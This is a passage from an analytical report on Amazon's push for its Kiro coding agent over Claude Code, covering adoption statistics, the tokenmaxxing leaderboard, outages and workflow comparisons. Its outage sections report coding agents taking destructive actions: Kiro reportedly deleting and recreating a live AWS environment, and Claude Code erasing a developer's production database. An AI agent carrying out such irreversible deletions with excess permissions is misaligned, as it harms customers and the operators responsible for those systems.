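The people who wanted permission to use Claude Code generally believed that a good coding agent would make them faster, while those in the Guardian's article doubted the gain or resented the pressure. Claude Code would not necessarily have helped the second group. Dina might have had fewer errors with a different harness, but the underlying model could have been the same, and Denny's colleagues would still have had to review the code.

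The timing also suggests these were separate complaints. In May 2025, before Kiro's release, Jacobs's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* described engineers under pressure to produce more with Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's earlier assistants. In June 2026, after Amazon had opened Claude Code to everyone, employees were still mocking AI tools in a Slack channel for memes, as Maiberg found in *Sloppenheimer* (2026). The meme behind that title surrounds the film character Oppenheimer with the logos of Kiro, Claude Code and an agent called Meshclaw, so whoever made it evidently didn't see Claude Code as the solution.

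### How many engineers the protest represents

Amazon does not seem to publish a current count of its software engineers. An Amazon job advertisement mentions "tens of thousands", and one from AWS gives a figure of more than 20,000 for AWS alone. *Inside Amazon's Engineering Culture* (Orosz, 2022) reported more than 35,000 software engineers company-wide, among more than 70,000 people in technical roles. That was four years before the thread, and Amazon has hired and laid off many people since. The table shows 1,500 as a share of each group, assuming everyone who endorsed the request belonged to it.

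| Group | Size | 1,500 as a share | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers at AWS | over 20,000 | at most 7.5% | AWS |
| Software engineers at Amazon, 2022 | over 35,000 | at most 4.3% | Orosz |
| All technical roles at Amazon, 2022 | over 70,000 | at most 2.1% | Orosz |
| Corporate employees, 2026 | about 350,000 | 0.4% | Bansal |

If Amazon had between 30,000 and 60,000 software engineers in February 2026, the thread's 1,500 endorsements equalled 2.5% to 5% of that number. The other engineers were not necessarily content with the policy. Most of them may never have seen the thread. Others may have agreed but not wanted their names on a challenge to two senior vice presidents, if the forum displayed names, as workplace forums usually do. The layoffs would have made people more careful. By Amazon's standards, 1,500 endorsements is a lot for a request about one programming tool.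 The open letter of November 2025 attracted just over 1,000 signatures, even though it concerned the whole company and employees could sign it anonymously. The comparison is rough, because endorsing a request on a forum is much easier than signing a letter that accuses the chief executive of endangering democracy.

The number of endorsements is also higher because people who are unhappy with a tool are more likely than satisfied users to look for a thread about it, and because managers, sellers and others who write little code could endorse the request. The published accounts give no number for employees who read the thread and disagreed.

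An Amazon employee described this bias in the meme channel, telling Maiberg it was "a place to blow off steam so it skews negative". The employee, a self-described AI hater, said opinions there varied. Some posts celebrated getting Claude Code in place of Kiro, and others came from earnest Kiro users complaining about its limits. The 1,500 gathered in a different forum, but the channel probably attracts people in much the same way.

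A survey of randomly chosen engineers would be far better evidence of what engineers in general think than the views of 1,500 people who chose themselves. With 1,000 answers, its margin of error would be about three percentage points. It would need to be anonymous, to separate engineers who had used both tools from those who had used only one, and to ask which tool they would choose for each kind of work. Amazon could use Connections, a system that already puts questions to employees when they log in each morning. A former product manager told Bansal that the questions were increasingly about AI, including how often employees used it and whether they considered themselves power users. None of the questions she recalled was about which tool employees would prefer.

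## What Amazon's usage figures measure

Amazon answered complaints about Kiro with adoption figures. In February 2026 the company said roughly 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro at least once in January, as Slashdot relayed from Business Insider. In May, as Amazon opened Claude Code and Codex to its corporate staff, a spokesperson said 83% of its engineers had "adopted" Kiro and that teams were still "primarily using" it. Employees told the Financial Times in February that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

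The 1,500 employees who had backed Claude Code could have accepted all of these numbers and still preferred it, because a count of Kiro's users does not show which tool is better.

### What each percentage counts

The January figure has the clearest definition. Amazon counted software engineers who used Kiro at least once that month, so an engineer who asked it one question counted the same as one who worked in it all day. The count may also include people who became Kiro users only by updating Q Developer's command-line tool.

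The May figure is vaguer because Amazon did not define "adopted". It could mean that an engineer had tried Kiro at least once, had used it in the past month or used it regularly. Futurism wrote that 83% of engineers were "leaning on" Kiro, which suggests more dependence than "adopted" does.

The 80% target that employees described covered AI in general. An engineer who used Q Developer every week, or Claude Code with approval, would have met it without opening Kiro. The Times of India obscured this distinction by quoting the 70% figure and adding that Amazon wanted to push "that number" higher. Amazon may well have wanted more Kiro users, but the 80% target did not measure Kiro use. Amazon's published reply to the Financial Times did not address the target.

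| Figure | Who | What counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% | Software engineers | Using Kiro at least once | January 2026 | Slashdot |
| 83% | Engineers | Having "adopted" Kiro, undefined | Not stated; given in May 2026 | Futurism |
| 80% (a target) | Developers | Using any AI tool for coding | Each week | Financial Times |

### How 70% can mean 32%

A figure like Amazon's 70% measures reach, the share of people who used a tool at all in some period. It doesn't measure intensity, which is how much they used it. Suppose a company has 100 engineers and a month has 20 working days. If 30 engineers use Kiro every working day, 40 use it on one day and 30 never use it, reach for the month is 70%, but the engineers use Kiro on only 32% of their combined working days.

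Over the month, 70 of the 100 used Kiro, so monthly reach is 70%. If the 40 occasional users' single uses are spread evenly over four weeks, ten fall in each week. Adding the 30 daily users gives a weekly reach of 40%. On an average day, two occasional users join the 30 daily users, so daily reach is 32%.

The regulars account for 600 of the 640 days of Kiro use, or 94%. The median engineer used it on one day that month. A spokesperson for this company could truthfully say that 70% of its engineers used Kiro, although most of them hardly used it.

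Other patterns would produce the same monthly figure:

| Pattern among 100 engineers | Monthly reach | Weekly reach | Daily reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 use Kiro every day | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 30 use it every day, 40 once | 70% | 40% | 32% |
| 70 use it once | 70% | 17.5% | 3.5% |

Amazon's engineers were probably somewhere between the extremes, but the January figure does not show where. It also doesn't show how close Amazon was to its target, which was not necessarily ten points away. The 70% is monthly and the 80% weekly, which makes Amazon look closer to the target than it was. The 70% also leaves out every AI tool except Kiro, which makes Amazon look further away, and the two errors may not cancel out.

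### Whether Kiro grew between January and May

A rise from 70% to 83% in about four months would be respectable growth if Amazon measured the same thing both times. If "adopted" meant "has ever used", the figure could rise even as people stopped using Kiro. For example, 70 of 100 engineers might try Kiro in January and 13 others by May, while half of the first group stops using it. Then 83 engineers would have tried Kiro, but only 48 would still use it.

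Layoffs could explain only a little of the rise. Amazon announced 16,000 corporate job cuts in January, a little under 5% of its corporate staff. Even if engineers lost their jobs at that rate, and none of those who left had used Kiro, the share would have risen from 70% to about 74%.

Kiro use probably did grow, because the tool was still new and managers were pressing engineers to use AI. Amazon could have shown how much it grew just by reporting the January measure again for April.

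### Why use under a restriction does not show preference

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, which works when people can choose freely. Until May 2026, many engineers who would have picked Claude Code may have used Kiro because it needed no approval.

Suppose 40 of 100 engineers prefer Kiro and 60 prefer Claude Code. Of those 60, 17 get approval to use Claude Code or go without an AI tool, and the other 43 settle for Kiro. Kiro then has 83% adoption, the same as if 83 engineers preferred it, even though most prefer Claude Code.

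The spokesperson's statement that teams were "primarily using" Kiro has the same problem. It is closer to what an outsider would want to know, because it compares use of Kiro with use of other tools, but the spokesperson gave no figure. The statement also dates from when Amazon lifted the restriction, so it describes what teams did before most of them could freely use anything else.

The share of engineers who did not use Kiro is a bit more informative. About three in ten software engineers did not use it once in January, although it was the company's standard AI development environment. Some will have been on leave or between projects. Others may have stayed with Q Developer, had an exception for Claude Code or avoided AI altogether. The published figure does not separate these reasons, which have very different implications for Kiro.

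### The figures that would show a preference

The best evidence would be the share of engineers' work done with each tool since May 2026. Each tool's reach over the same period would not be enough, because engineers can use more than one. If every engineer used Claude Code all week and opened Kiro once, both tools would have a weekly reach of 100%.

A useful comparison would look at engineers who had set up both tools and count the code changes each tool helped write that colleagues accepted. It would separate kinds of work, since Kiro might be better for AWS projects and worse elsewhere. It would also need to run for several months, because many people would try Claude Code in May out of curiosity and some would return to Kiro. Tokens would be a poor unit, because a tool whose harness used more of them for the same work would appear more popular.

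Even these numbers would be an imperfect measure of preference. Engineers had used Kiro for months by then and might stay with it out of habit, or because a manager told the whole team to. If Claude Code still gained a large share, that would be strong evidence that engineers preferred it, but a large share for Kiro would be harder to interpret, at least in the first few months.

Amazon probably has much of the data. The Information's *Amazon Tracking Employee Usage of AI* describes an internal system called Clarity, which records how often employees use AI tools, as well as their office attendance. Clarity shows overall AI use by team, and at least some managers can see which tools people use, including Kiro. Since Claude Code and Codex run through Amazon Bedrock at Amazon, the company should also know how much its staff use them.

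Amazon does not appear to have published usage shares by tool for any month since May. Because it sells Kiro, Amazon would have good reason to announce that its own engineers still chose Kiro once they had alternatives. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence against Kiro, because Amazon also sells access to Claude Code and might not want to advertise a win for either product.

### From measuring use to setting targets

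The Guardian viewed an Amazon dashboard that showed teams their adoption, engagement and depth of use of generative AI. Jack, a software engineer who had been at Amazon for more than ten years, told Bansal that some managers used it to try to get at least 80% of their team to use AI tools every week. Another engineer, Sarah, said her team's principal engineer checked the dashboard daily.

A target for each team is stricter than the same target for the whole company. If 80% of all developers must use AI weekly, a team whose work is poorly suited to AI can ignore it while others make up the difference, but if every team must reach 80%, that team has to find uses for AI too.

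Amazon's retail division measured adoption by team. According to an internal document that Business Insider obtained, about 60% of the division's engineering teams had adopted AI practices by February, and Amazon expected 80% to do so over time. This 80% differs from the one in the Financial Times because a team can adopt AI practices while several of its members rarely use AI. Under the document's output goals, most teams were to triple their software release speed, and at least 25 were to aim for a tenfold gain. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* summarizes the document.

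One of the division's measures was "Value Deriving Events", which included generating an output or giving feedback. This measure could count output that was never used, such as when Dina, the developer in the Guardian's article, sometimes threw away everything Kiro had produced. The division also tracked Net Promoter Scores, a common survey measure of whether users would recommend a product. Scores for Kiro and Claude Code from people who had used both would answer the critics far better than an adoption rate, but People Matters gives no scores.

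The document acknowledged the risk by citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but it still told managers to "set clear adoption and engagement targets". Engineers had already objected to central mandates, unclear measures of success and the work of reporting their own progress. Amazon responded by automating the reports and giving teams more freedom over tools. A spokesperson said that the company did not centrally mandate specific AI tools, which is hard to reconcile with the approval rule for Claude Code.

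One argument for targets is that most people won't try a new way of working without some incentive. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, making this argument and also warning that "you get the behavior that you create the incentive for". A weekly target might bring in engineers who would have found AI useful but never got around to trying it, but it would count them the same as people who send one pointless prompt a week.

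### KiroRank and MeshClaw

Pointless prompts became a more serious problem when employees could compete over how many tokens they used. Some Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked staff by their AI use. Amazon shut it down on May 29, 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*).

Token counts are easy to inflate because an AI agent can keep working unattended. If each of the 100 engineers uses a million tokens on every day they work with Kiro, the monthly total is 640 million. If one of the daily users then leaves agents running on needless tasks and uses another 640 million tokens, the company's total doubles and that engineer goes to the top of the leaderboard. Monthly, weekly and daily reach do not change, and the extra tokens add no useful code.

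Some Amazon employees said that colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool, for unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), a republished Financial Times story. Amazon had begun to deploy MeshClaw widely that spring, and employees could use it to create agents that deployed code, sorted email or worked with apps such as Slack. "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one employee told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

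Those employees were talking about other people, who might have disagreed about which tasks were needless. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* provides better evidence because it includes admissions from some employees that they deliberately cheated to climb the ranks. One did so after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. None of the accounts estimates how many people cheated or what share of Amazon's tokens they wasted.

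It is also unclear whether tokens used through MeshClaw counted on KiroRank. Some reports say KiroRank scored activity on Kiro, while 404 Media describes it as a ranking by use of AI tools in general. The Financial Times referred to "leaderboards," plural, so the people running needless MeshClaw agents may have been competing on a different one.

If KiroRank did count only Kiro, it gave engineers a reason to use Kiro unrelated to its quality. This probably had little effect on the 83% adoption figure, because the most competitive users would have counted as adopters anyway. It would matter much more for claims about how heavily engineers used Kiro that spring.

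The cheating is not evidence that Kiro was bad, because people can waste tokens with a tool of any quality. Meta employees had a similar leaderboard, called Claudeonomics, and reportedly inflated their counts too.

### Amazon's account of the leaderboard

Amazon said KiroRank had been an informal project. A spokesperson said it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake", according to Business Insider's *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026). The company told the Financial Times that the employees behind it had wanted to show colleagues how AI could speed up their work. Amazon also called the leaderboard a beta version that the company had never approved.

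The explanations for the closure differ somewhat. Treadwell, one of the November memo's two signers, told staff that the leaderboard had begun with "good intentions" but had added costs because employees inflated their token use, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which cites the Financial Times. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," Treadwell said. In the internal announcement, Amazon said KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI tools, according to 404 Media. Both explanations may be true, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost, and Treadwell's remarks support that suspicion.

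Amazon describes KiroRank, a leaderboard made by employees, as unofficial. That is plausible, and no account contradicts it. But employees also described pressure from a weekly target and from managers who watched dashboards, and the company was responsible for both.

Amazon had told staff that it would not use token statistics in performance evaluations, but several employees doubted that managers were ignoring them. NeuronFeed's *Amazon employees tokenmaxxing to hit AI usage targets on internal leaderboards* quotes one as saying, "Managers are looking at it." It also reports that Amazon had restricted access to the statistics so that only an employee and that employee's manager could see them. This reduced competition between colleagues, but managers, whose opinions mattered most for promotions, still had the numbers.

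Employees had other reasons for suspicion. According to The Information, assessments for everyone up for promotion in Amazon's supply chain optimization unit included questions about how the person had used AI, with specific examples and measurable outcomes. Lisa, the supply chain engineer, told Bansal that promotion documents now included a question about how the candidate had used AI. MacLachlan, the company's spokesperson, said that Amazon did not instruct managers to consider "AI utilization" in evaluations. This could be literally true if "utilization" means the amount of use, because the questions were about what someone had achieved with AI, but engineers hoping for promotion may have seen little difference.

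Amazon said it still tracked tokens to understand costs and efficiency, but discouraged using them to measure developers' productivity. To evaluate AI use, it turned to a measure called "normalised deployments". Press reports differ on whether this measures developers' habits or their output. According to heise, it captures how regularly developers use AI to write meaningful code. Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* describes it as AI-assisted code that ships.

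Either measure would be harder to inflate than a token count, because running an agent all night without a real task would raise only the token count. Engineers could still inflate a count of shipped code by splitting one change into five. That count also would not show whether they preferred Kiro, unless Amazon reported it separately for each tool.

### The role guidelines of October 2026

On October 27, 2026, Amazon published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to its software engineers and their managers. The memo introduced a new version of the engineers' role guidelines, which describe what the company expects of people in the job. Terkowitz is a vice president and distinguished engineer in Amazon's stores business. The senior engineers who worked on the guidelines had debated how much to say about AI. They decided to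 focus on engineers' impact on customers, the business and their teams, because any definition of good AI practice would probably look outdated within a year.

The memo says it is best to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but that these take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. Amazon had therefore sometimes relied on token use, adoption of AI tools and the number of code changes, which the memo calls "deeply flawed" and "disconnected from what matters". Amazon had defended Kiro in February and May with adoption figures of this kind, although the memo criticized them as a way to judge engineers, not as a way to choose between tools.

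Amazon kept the metrics, writing that the numbers "correlate well with the outputs that matter", partly because the teams that used AI most had become more productive. *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that Amazon gave no figures for those gains. Even a strong correlation would have several possible explanations. AI may have made the teams better, or good teams may have been quicker to learn a new tool. Teams working on new products may also find AI more useful and release more code than teams maintaining old systems.

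The other part of the explanation, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026), is that people who were "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics" were falling behind. This is somewhat circular. If falling behind means having lower numbers on the same flawed metrics, the correlation is unsurprising.

Managers were advised to look at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use, and to find out why some people used it so little and whether the heaviest users were delivering more. This is better than looking at a single percentage. Among the 100 engineers in the example, the 10th percentile is zero days of Kiro and the 90th is 20, a split that the monthly reach of 70% doesn't show.

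The memo told engineers who got nothing out of AI to treat this as "a finding, not a failing", document the reasons and take them to their manager. Osmonbekov's *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (2026) presents this advice as part of a call to use AI judiciously. It would have helped Lisa, who disliked the pressure to use AI every day. But the memo also urged anyone who had not yet brought AI into their daily work to do so as soon as possible, and said it was appropriate for engineers to use usage metrics when thinking about their careers. Tilo notes that the memo does not say whether Amazon uses these metrics in formal reviews or promotion decisions. If managers were counting, an engineer with a low count would still be safer running a few more prompts than writing down why AI didn't help.

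## Outages linked to Amazon's AI tools

While Amazon was steering its engineers toward Kiro, the press linked the company's AI tools to a 13-hour interruption of an AWS service in December 2025 and to failures of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reported that the December incident and an earlier one raised doubts inside the company about autonomous AI assistants. Amazon published a correction after each round of coverage and blamed human error both times.

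Nobody disputes that the outages happened, but their causes are contested. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never published its internal report on the December incident, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from anonymous employees, leaked documents and Amazon's replies.

### Cost Explorer, December 2025

AWS Cost Explorer shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro change the system behind it. The table compares the newspaper's account, as GeekWire relayed it, with Amazon's published correction and a statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

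| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role gave an engineer too much access |
| Human control | Engineers let the agent act without intervening | Kiro asks for authorization by default |
| Effect | A 13-hour interruption | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | AI tools had been involved in an earlier disruption | No second event affected AWS |

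The two sides largely agree that the outage was small. The affected region was in mainland China, and customers' own servers, storage and databases kept running. Even a senior AWS employee who criticized the outages to the Financial Times called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

The dispute over a second incident is mostly about where it happened. Techzine connects it with Amazon Q Developer, the older assistant. The Financial Times had reported Amazon's position that the incident did not affect a "customer-facing AWS service", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon did not deny that the incident occurred. Retellings also vary in how they date the outages. A Reuters story in The Standard, *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, puts both in December, while GeekWire's account of the same report says only "recent months".

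The sides disagree about the cause, although both could be partly right. Kiro's harness can ask the engineer for confirmation before it deletes anything. If the engineer agrees, or has turned that step off, the harness runs the command with the engineer's access rights. On AWS, those rights can come from a role, which is a named set of permissions. If the role doesn't allow deletion, the command fails even if the engineer approved it.

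Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push changes, but in December it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. Amazon is therefore right that a correctly configured role would have prevented the outage. If the four sources are right, Kiro also chose a drastic repair.

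Amazon also called the involvement of AI a "coincidence", saying the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. That is true of the misconfigured role but less convincing about the deletion, because an engineer who knew that customers were using the service might have looked for a smaller fix. "Coincidence" would be fair if engineers with the same excessive access were about as likely as Kiro to delete the environment by hand, but there is no evidence either way.

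It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon told the press that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, Engadget reported, but did not say whether the engineer had kept that setting. "User error" is a good description if the engineer approved Kiro's request. If the engineer had turned the requests off, the agent was acting on its own, which is closer to the senior AWS employee's account.

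Afterward, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This suggests that an engineer, and therefore an agent, could previously access at least some of those systems without a colleague's approval. The two-person rule that The Verge mentions may have covered only ordinary code changes.

### The shopping site, March 2026

On March 2, 2026, Amazon's site showed wrong delivery times at checkout. The fault caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. A larger outage on March 5 led to 6.3 million lost orders. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. At the time, Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026,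 *Proceed with caution*).

Treadwell, who had signed the November memo, told staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently" and reviewed the failures in part of a weekly retail technology meeting on March 10. Business Insider, the Financial Times and CNBC each reported on internal documents about the failures, and Amazon issued its second correction in response.

| Point | Reports based on internal documents | Amazon |
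|---|---|---|
| March 2 outage | Amazon Q was a primary contributor | Only one incident, which it does not date, involved an AI tool |
| March 5 outage | Someone made a change without the formal approval process | None of the incidents involved AI-written code |
| Earlier incidents | "GenAI-assisted changes" had been a factor since the third quarter of 2025 | The correction covers outages within a single week |
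| New rules | Junior and mid-level engineers would need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for work with AI tools |

Amazon acknowledges that AI played a role in one incident, probably the one on March 2, for which Business Insider's documents mention Amazon Q. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the two accounts are fairly consistent, because an AI tool can contribute to an outage without writing any of the code if a person acts on its advice.

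Amazon's further claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because the company describes the bad advice in the same correction. Amazon seems to be using "cause" to mean the weakness in its systems that let one team's mistake spread so far, which explains the size of the outage but not why the mistake was made.

Even if AI was entirely to blame for the March 2 outage, that outage accounted for less than 2% of the roughly 6.4 million orders lost on the two days. A change that skipped the formal approval process caused the rest. If Amazon is right that no AI tool was involved in the larger outage, headlines about AI breaking its store focused mostly on the smaller one.

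Someone removed the line about "GenAI-assisted changes" from the meeting document before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions, according to Roytburg. The line may have been removed because it was embarrassing, or because a closer look at the incidents did not support it. The draft was written before the discussion, so it is decent evidence of what somebody at Amazon suspected but weaker evidence of what the company found.

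Amazon's correction does not refute the deleted line, because the correction addressed a few outages in one week and the line described a pattern over more than five months. That pattern would have begun before the November memo, so the push toward Kiro can't have started it.

### The sign-off rule and the 90-day measures

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's plans for the March 10 meeting included a rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement. *Governing AI Agents*, an analysis from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, leaves out the denial and presents the extra reviews as fact and as a model for other companies.

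Press reports on internal documents also describe a 90-day program that Canadian Occupational Safety calls a "code safety reset". It applied to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers changing those systems had to get extra approvals, document the change in an internal tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this approach "controlled friction", according to CNBC, and acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established.

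The 90-day measures may explain why the newspaper and the company contradict each other. An engineer changing the payment system would need more approvals than before, with or without AI. Amazon could then say that it had no new approval rule for AI, while its engineers noticed that their AI-assisted changes needed more approvals. Or Treadwell may have proposed a rule specific to AI that Amazon then dropped. The full email would probably show which explanation is right, but the press has quoted only parts of it.

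The 90-day measures reportedly depended on which system an engineer was changing, whatever tool the engineer used. If they began around the March 10 meeting, they lasted until about June 8 and were still in force when Amazon opened Claude Code and Codex to its corporate staff. Amazon would then have been giving engineers more choice of tools while checking their most important changes more strictly. Those decisions are consistent if managers thought the main danger was poor review, although the published accounts of Haughwout's note do not connect it with the outages.

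### Whether the outages count against Kiro

The Cost Explorer interruption is the only one of these incidents with a reported link to Kiro. The tool in the March 2 documents was Amazon Q, and Amazon was moving its engineers from Q Developer to Kiro. A supporter of the November memo could have cited that outage as a reason for the switch.

Even if Kiro were linked to more outages than Claude Code, it would not necessarily be less safe, because engineers may have used it more. If they made 90,000 changes with Kiro and 10,000 with Claude Code, and one change in 10,000 caused an outage with either tool, Kiro would be involved in nine outages and Claude Code in one, although the tools were equally safe. Amazon has not published how many changes its engineers made with each tool or how many of those changes failed.

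Amazon's approval rule made the comparison even more lopsided. Engineers used Kiro on live systems, while many of Claude Code's mistakes at Amazon would have happened in experiments, where they could not take down a service. Almost any tool in Kiro's position would have been linked to more outages.

Outside Amazon, Claude Code has caused a similar accident. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev later recovered the database with help from AWS support. He blamed himself for having "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

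Claude Code, like Kiro, has settings that make it ask before it acts, and some programmers loosen them to save time. Grigorev's accident shows that this kind of failure isn't unique to Kiro, but one accident with each tool can't show which is more prone to it. A fair comparison would give both agents the same repair jobs on copies of a live system, with identical permissions, and count how often each tried to delete something it should have kept. None of the reporting on the outages includes such a test. The underlying model might matter too, and since Kiro ran largely on Claude, both accidents may have involved the same family of models.

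The bad advice in March is also a poor guide to which tool to choose. The Wharton analysis calls it a hallucination, meaning that the AI made it up, but Amazon says the tool drew its conclusion from a real but outdated wiki page. Claude Code could have made the same mistake if an engineer had connected it to the same wiki. Updating the page or marking it as outdated would help with every tool.

In defending Kiro, Amazon said the December failure could have happened with any developer tool. If so, Kiro offered no special protection against it, which weakens one possible argument for preferring Kiro. Approving a tool for production code evidently did not make it safe to use with excessive permissions.

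The evidence for a problem with review is somewhat stronger because it doesn't depend on comparing tools. An unapproved change led to the largest outage, and Amazon responded to both cases by requiring more checks. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one anonymous opinion, but Garman later described a related strain to Platformer. Garman said development teams that rely heavily on AI spend less time coding and more time "babysitting deployments" because the systems that put code into service have not caught up.

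Amazon has since begun to move testing into the coding stage, so that agents can check their work before it reaches a live system. Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president in charge of agentic AI, told GeekWire in June 2026 about learning the value of this while using Kiro to rebuild a piece of AWS infrastructure as a private project. For four nights, the agent needed supervision at every step. On the fifth, after writing a proper specification and giving the agent a way to test its output, Sivasubramanian had a finished version in about two hours. Sivasubramanian's division makes Kiro, and the earlier attempts may have helped, but the tool was the same on all five nights.

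## How Kiro compares with Claude Code in tests, trials and surveys

Amazon designed Kiro around writing a specification before the code. Many Amazon engineers preferred Claude Code, which also did better in what appears to be the only public test of both tools on the same Claude model. In that June 2026 test, Claude Code passed about 75% of the backend checks and Kiro about 64%. But the test had only ten tasks, and larger studies of other harnesses mostly found smaller gaps.

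### One small feature in each tool

Kiro's makers demonstrate it on an online crafts shop, where an engineer types "Add a review system for products". In late 2025, the work then went through four steps, according to the *Concepts* page of Kiro's manual and The Decoder's account of the demonstration.

1. **Requirements.** Kiro generates short descriptions of what users want to do, such as reading, writing and filtering reviews, and saves them in a file called requirements.md. Each has acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished feature must meet, in the pattern "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". For example, when a customer submits a review without a star rating, the system shall display an error next to the rating field. The engineer checks the file before going on.
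2. **Design.** Kiro scans the shop's existing code and produces design.md, which covers how data will move through the shop and how the database will store reviews.
3. **Tasks.** Kiro splits the work into tasks in a third file, tasks.md, and puts them in order, so that the database table comes before the page that displays its contents. Each task refers back to a requirement and includes tests.
4. **Implementation.** Kiro works through the tasks and marks each one as it finishes, and the engineer reviews the changes.

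Claude Code left the method to the engineer. Anthropic called it "intentionally low-level and unopinionated" in 2025, and an engineer could type the same sentence and let the agent start coding. A March 2026 copy of Anthropic's guide, *Best Practices for Claude Code*, also recommends a more careful method. The engineer first switches to plan mode, in which the agent can read files and answer questions but not change anything, and asks how the shop handles products and customer accounts. The engineer then asks for a plan that names the files to change, and can edit that plan. The agent writes the code, tests it and compares it with the plan. Finally, it commits the change, saving it to the project's history with a description.

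Both tools could plan before coding, but Kiro spread its plan across three files, while planning was optional in Claude Code. Kiro's method is most useful when a misunderstanding would take a lot of work to fix. If the shop wants reviews only from people who bought the product, noticing that this rule is missing from requirements.md takes less work than rebuilding the finished feature. On a small job, reading the files can take longer than making the fix.

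In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes asking Kiro to fix a small bug and getting four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Böckeler compared this to using "a sledgehammer to crack a nut" and would rather have reviewed code than all that text. Böckeler often prepares some form of specification before using an agent, so the objection was to the amount of text rather than to specifications. This was one person's trial in September 2025, but an Amazon engineer who mostly fixed small bugs could easily have had the same complaint two months later, when Amazon issued its memo.

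### How both tools have changed

Amazon has since addressed much of that complaint. Kiro's *New Spec Workflows, Hunk-Based Edits, Task Hooks, and MCP Prompts* explains that, for a bug, Kiro generates a file recording the current behavior, the expected behavior and what must stay the same. In the free-shipping example from the start, the file would record that a customer with an order of exactly $25 currently pays for shipping, that this order should ship free, and that customers with smaller orders must still pay. For familiar features, an option called Quick Spec goes through all three planning phases without stopping for approval.

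Other changes made the work faster. In January 2026 Kiro added a button that runs all of a specification's tasks, which its makers said they had previously "refused to ship". On May 12, a week after Amazon opened Claude Code to its staff, Kiro's makers announced faster specifications and a check for mistakes in the requirements. Kiro can now also run independent tasks at the same time, according to Kiro's *Specs*. In the crafts shop, once the database table exists, one agent could build the review form while another builds the page that displays reviews.

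Anthropic's advice has moved closer to Kiro's method. In one course, Anthropic tells engineers to give Claude Code a written specification, question the resulting plan and save the approved version with the project. Claude Code can also work on several tasks at once and run scheduled jobs in the cloud, if the engineer's company allows it. An engineer who preferred Claude Code in February 2026 because it involved less paperwork would probably find a smaller difference between the two tools now.

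AWS released Kiro Crew on August 4, 2026. Kiro's existing autonomous mode handles individual tasks in one session. Crew keeps working while the developer is offline, remembers earlier sessions, runs scheduled jobs and coordinates several agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026). For example, it could go through a team's open code changes every morning and repair unreliable tests before anyone logs on.

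Crew began inside Amazon as MeshClaw, the tool that some employees reportedly ran on needless tasks to raise their token counts. Three employees built it on top of Kiro's command-line version because they wanted to start a task, walk away and come back to something worth reviewing. In less than six months, over 39,000 people at Amazon adopted it and nearly 500 contributed to it, according to Kiro's announcement.

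"Adopted" is as vague here as in Amazon's 83% figure for Kiro. The number of contributors is better evidence, because few people spend time improving a tool they consider useless. At least some Amazon staff evidently found Kiro's harness good enough to build on.

### The one direct test

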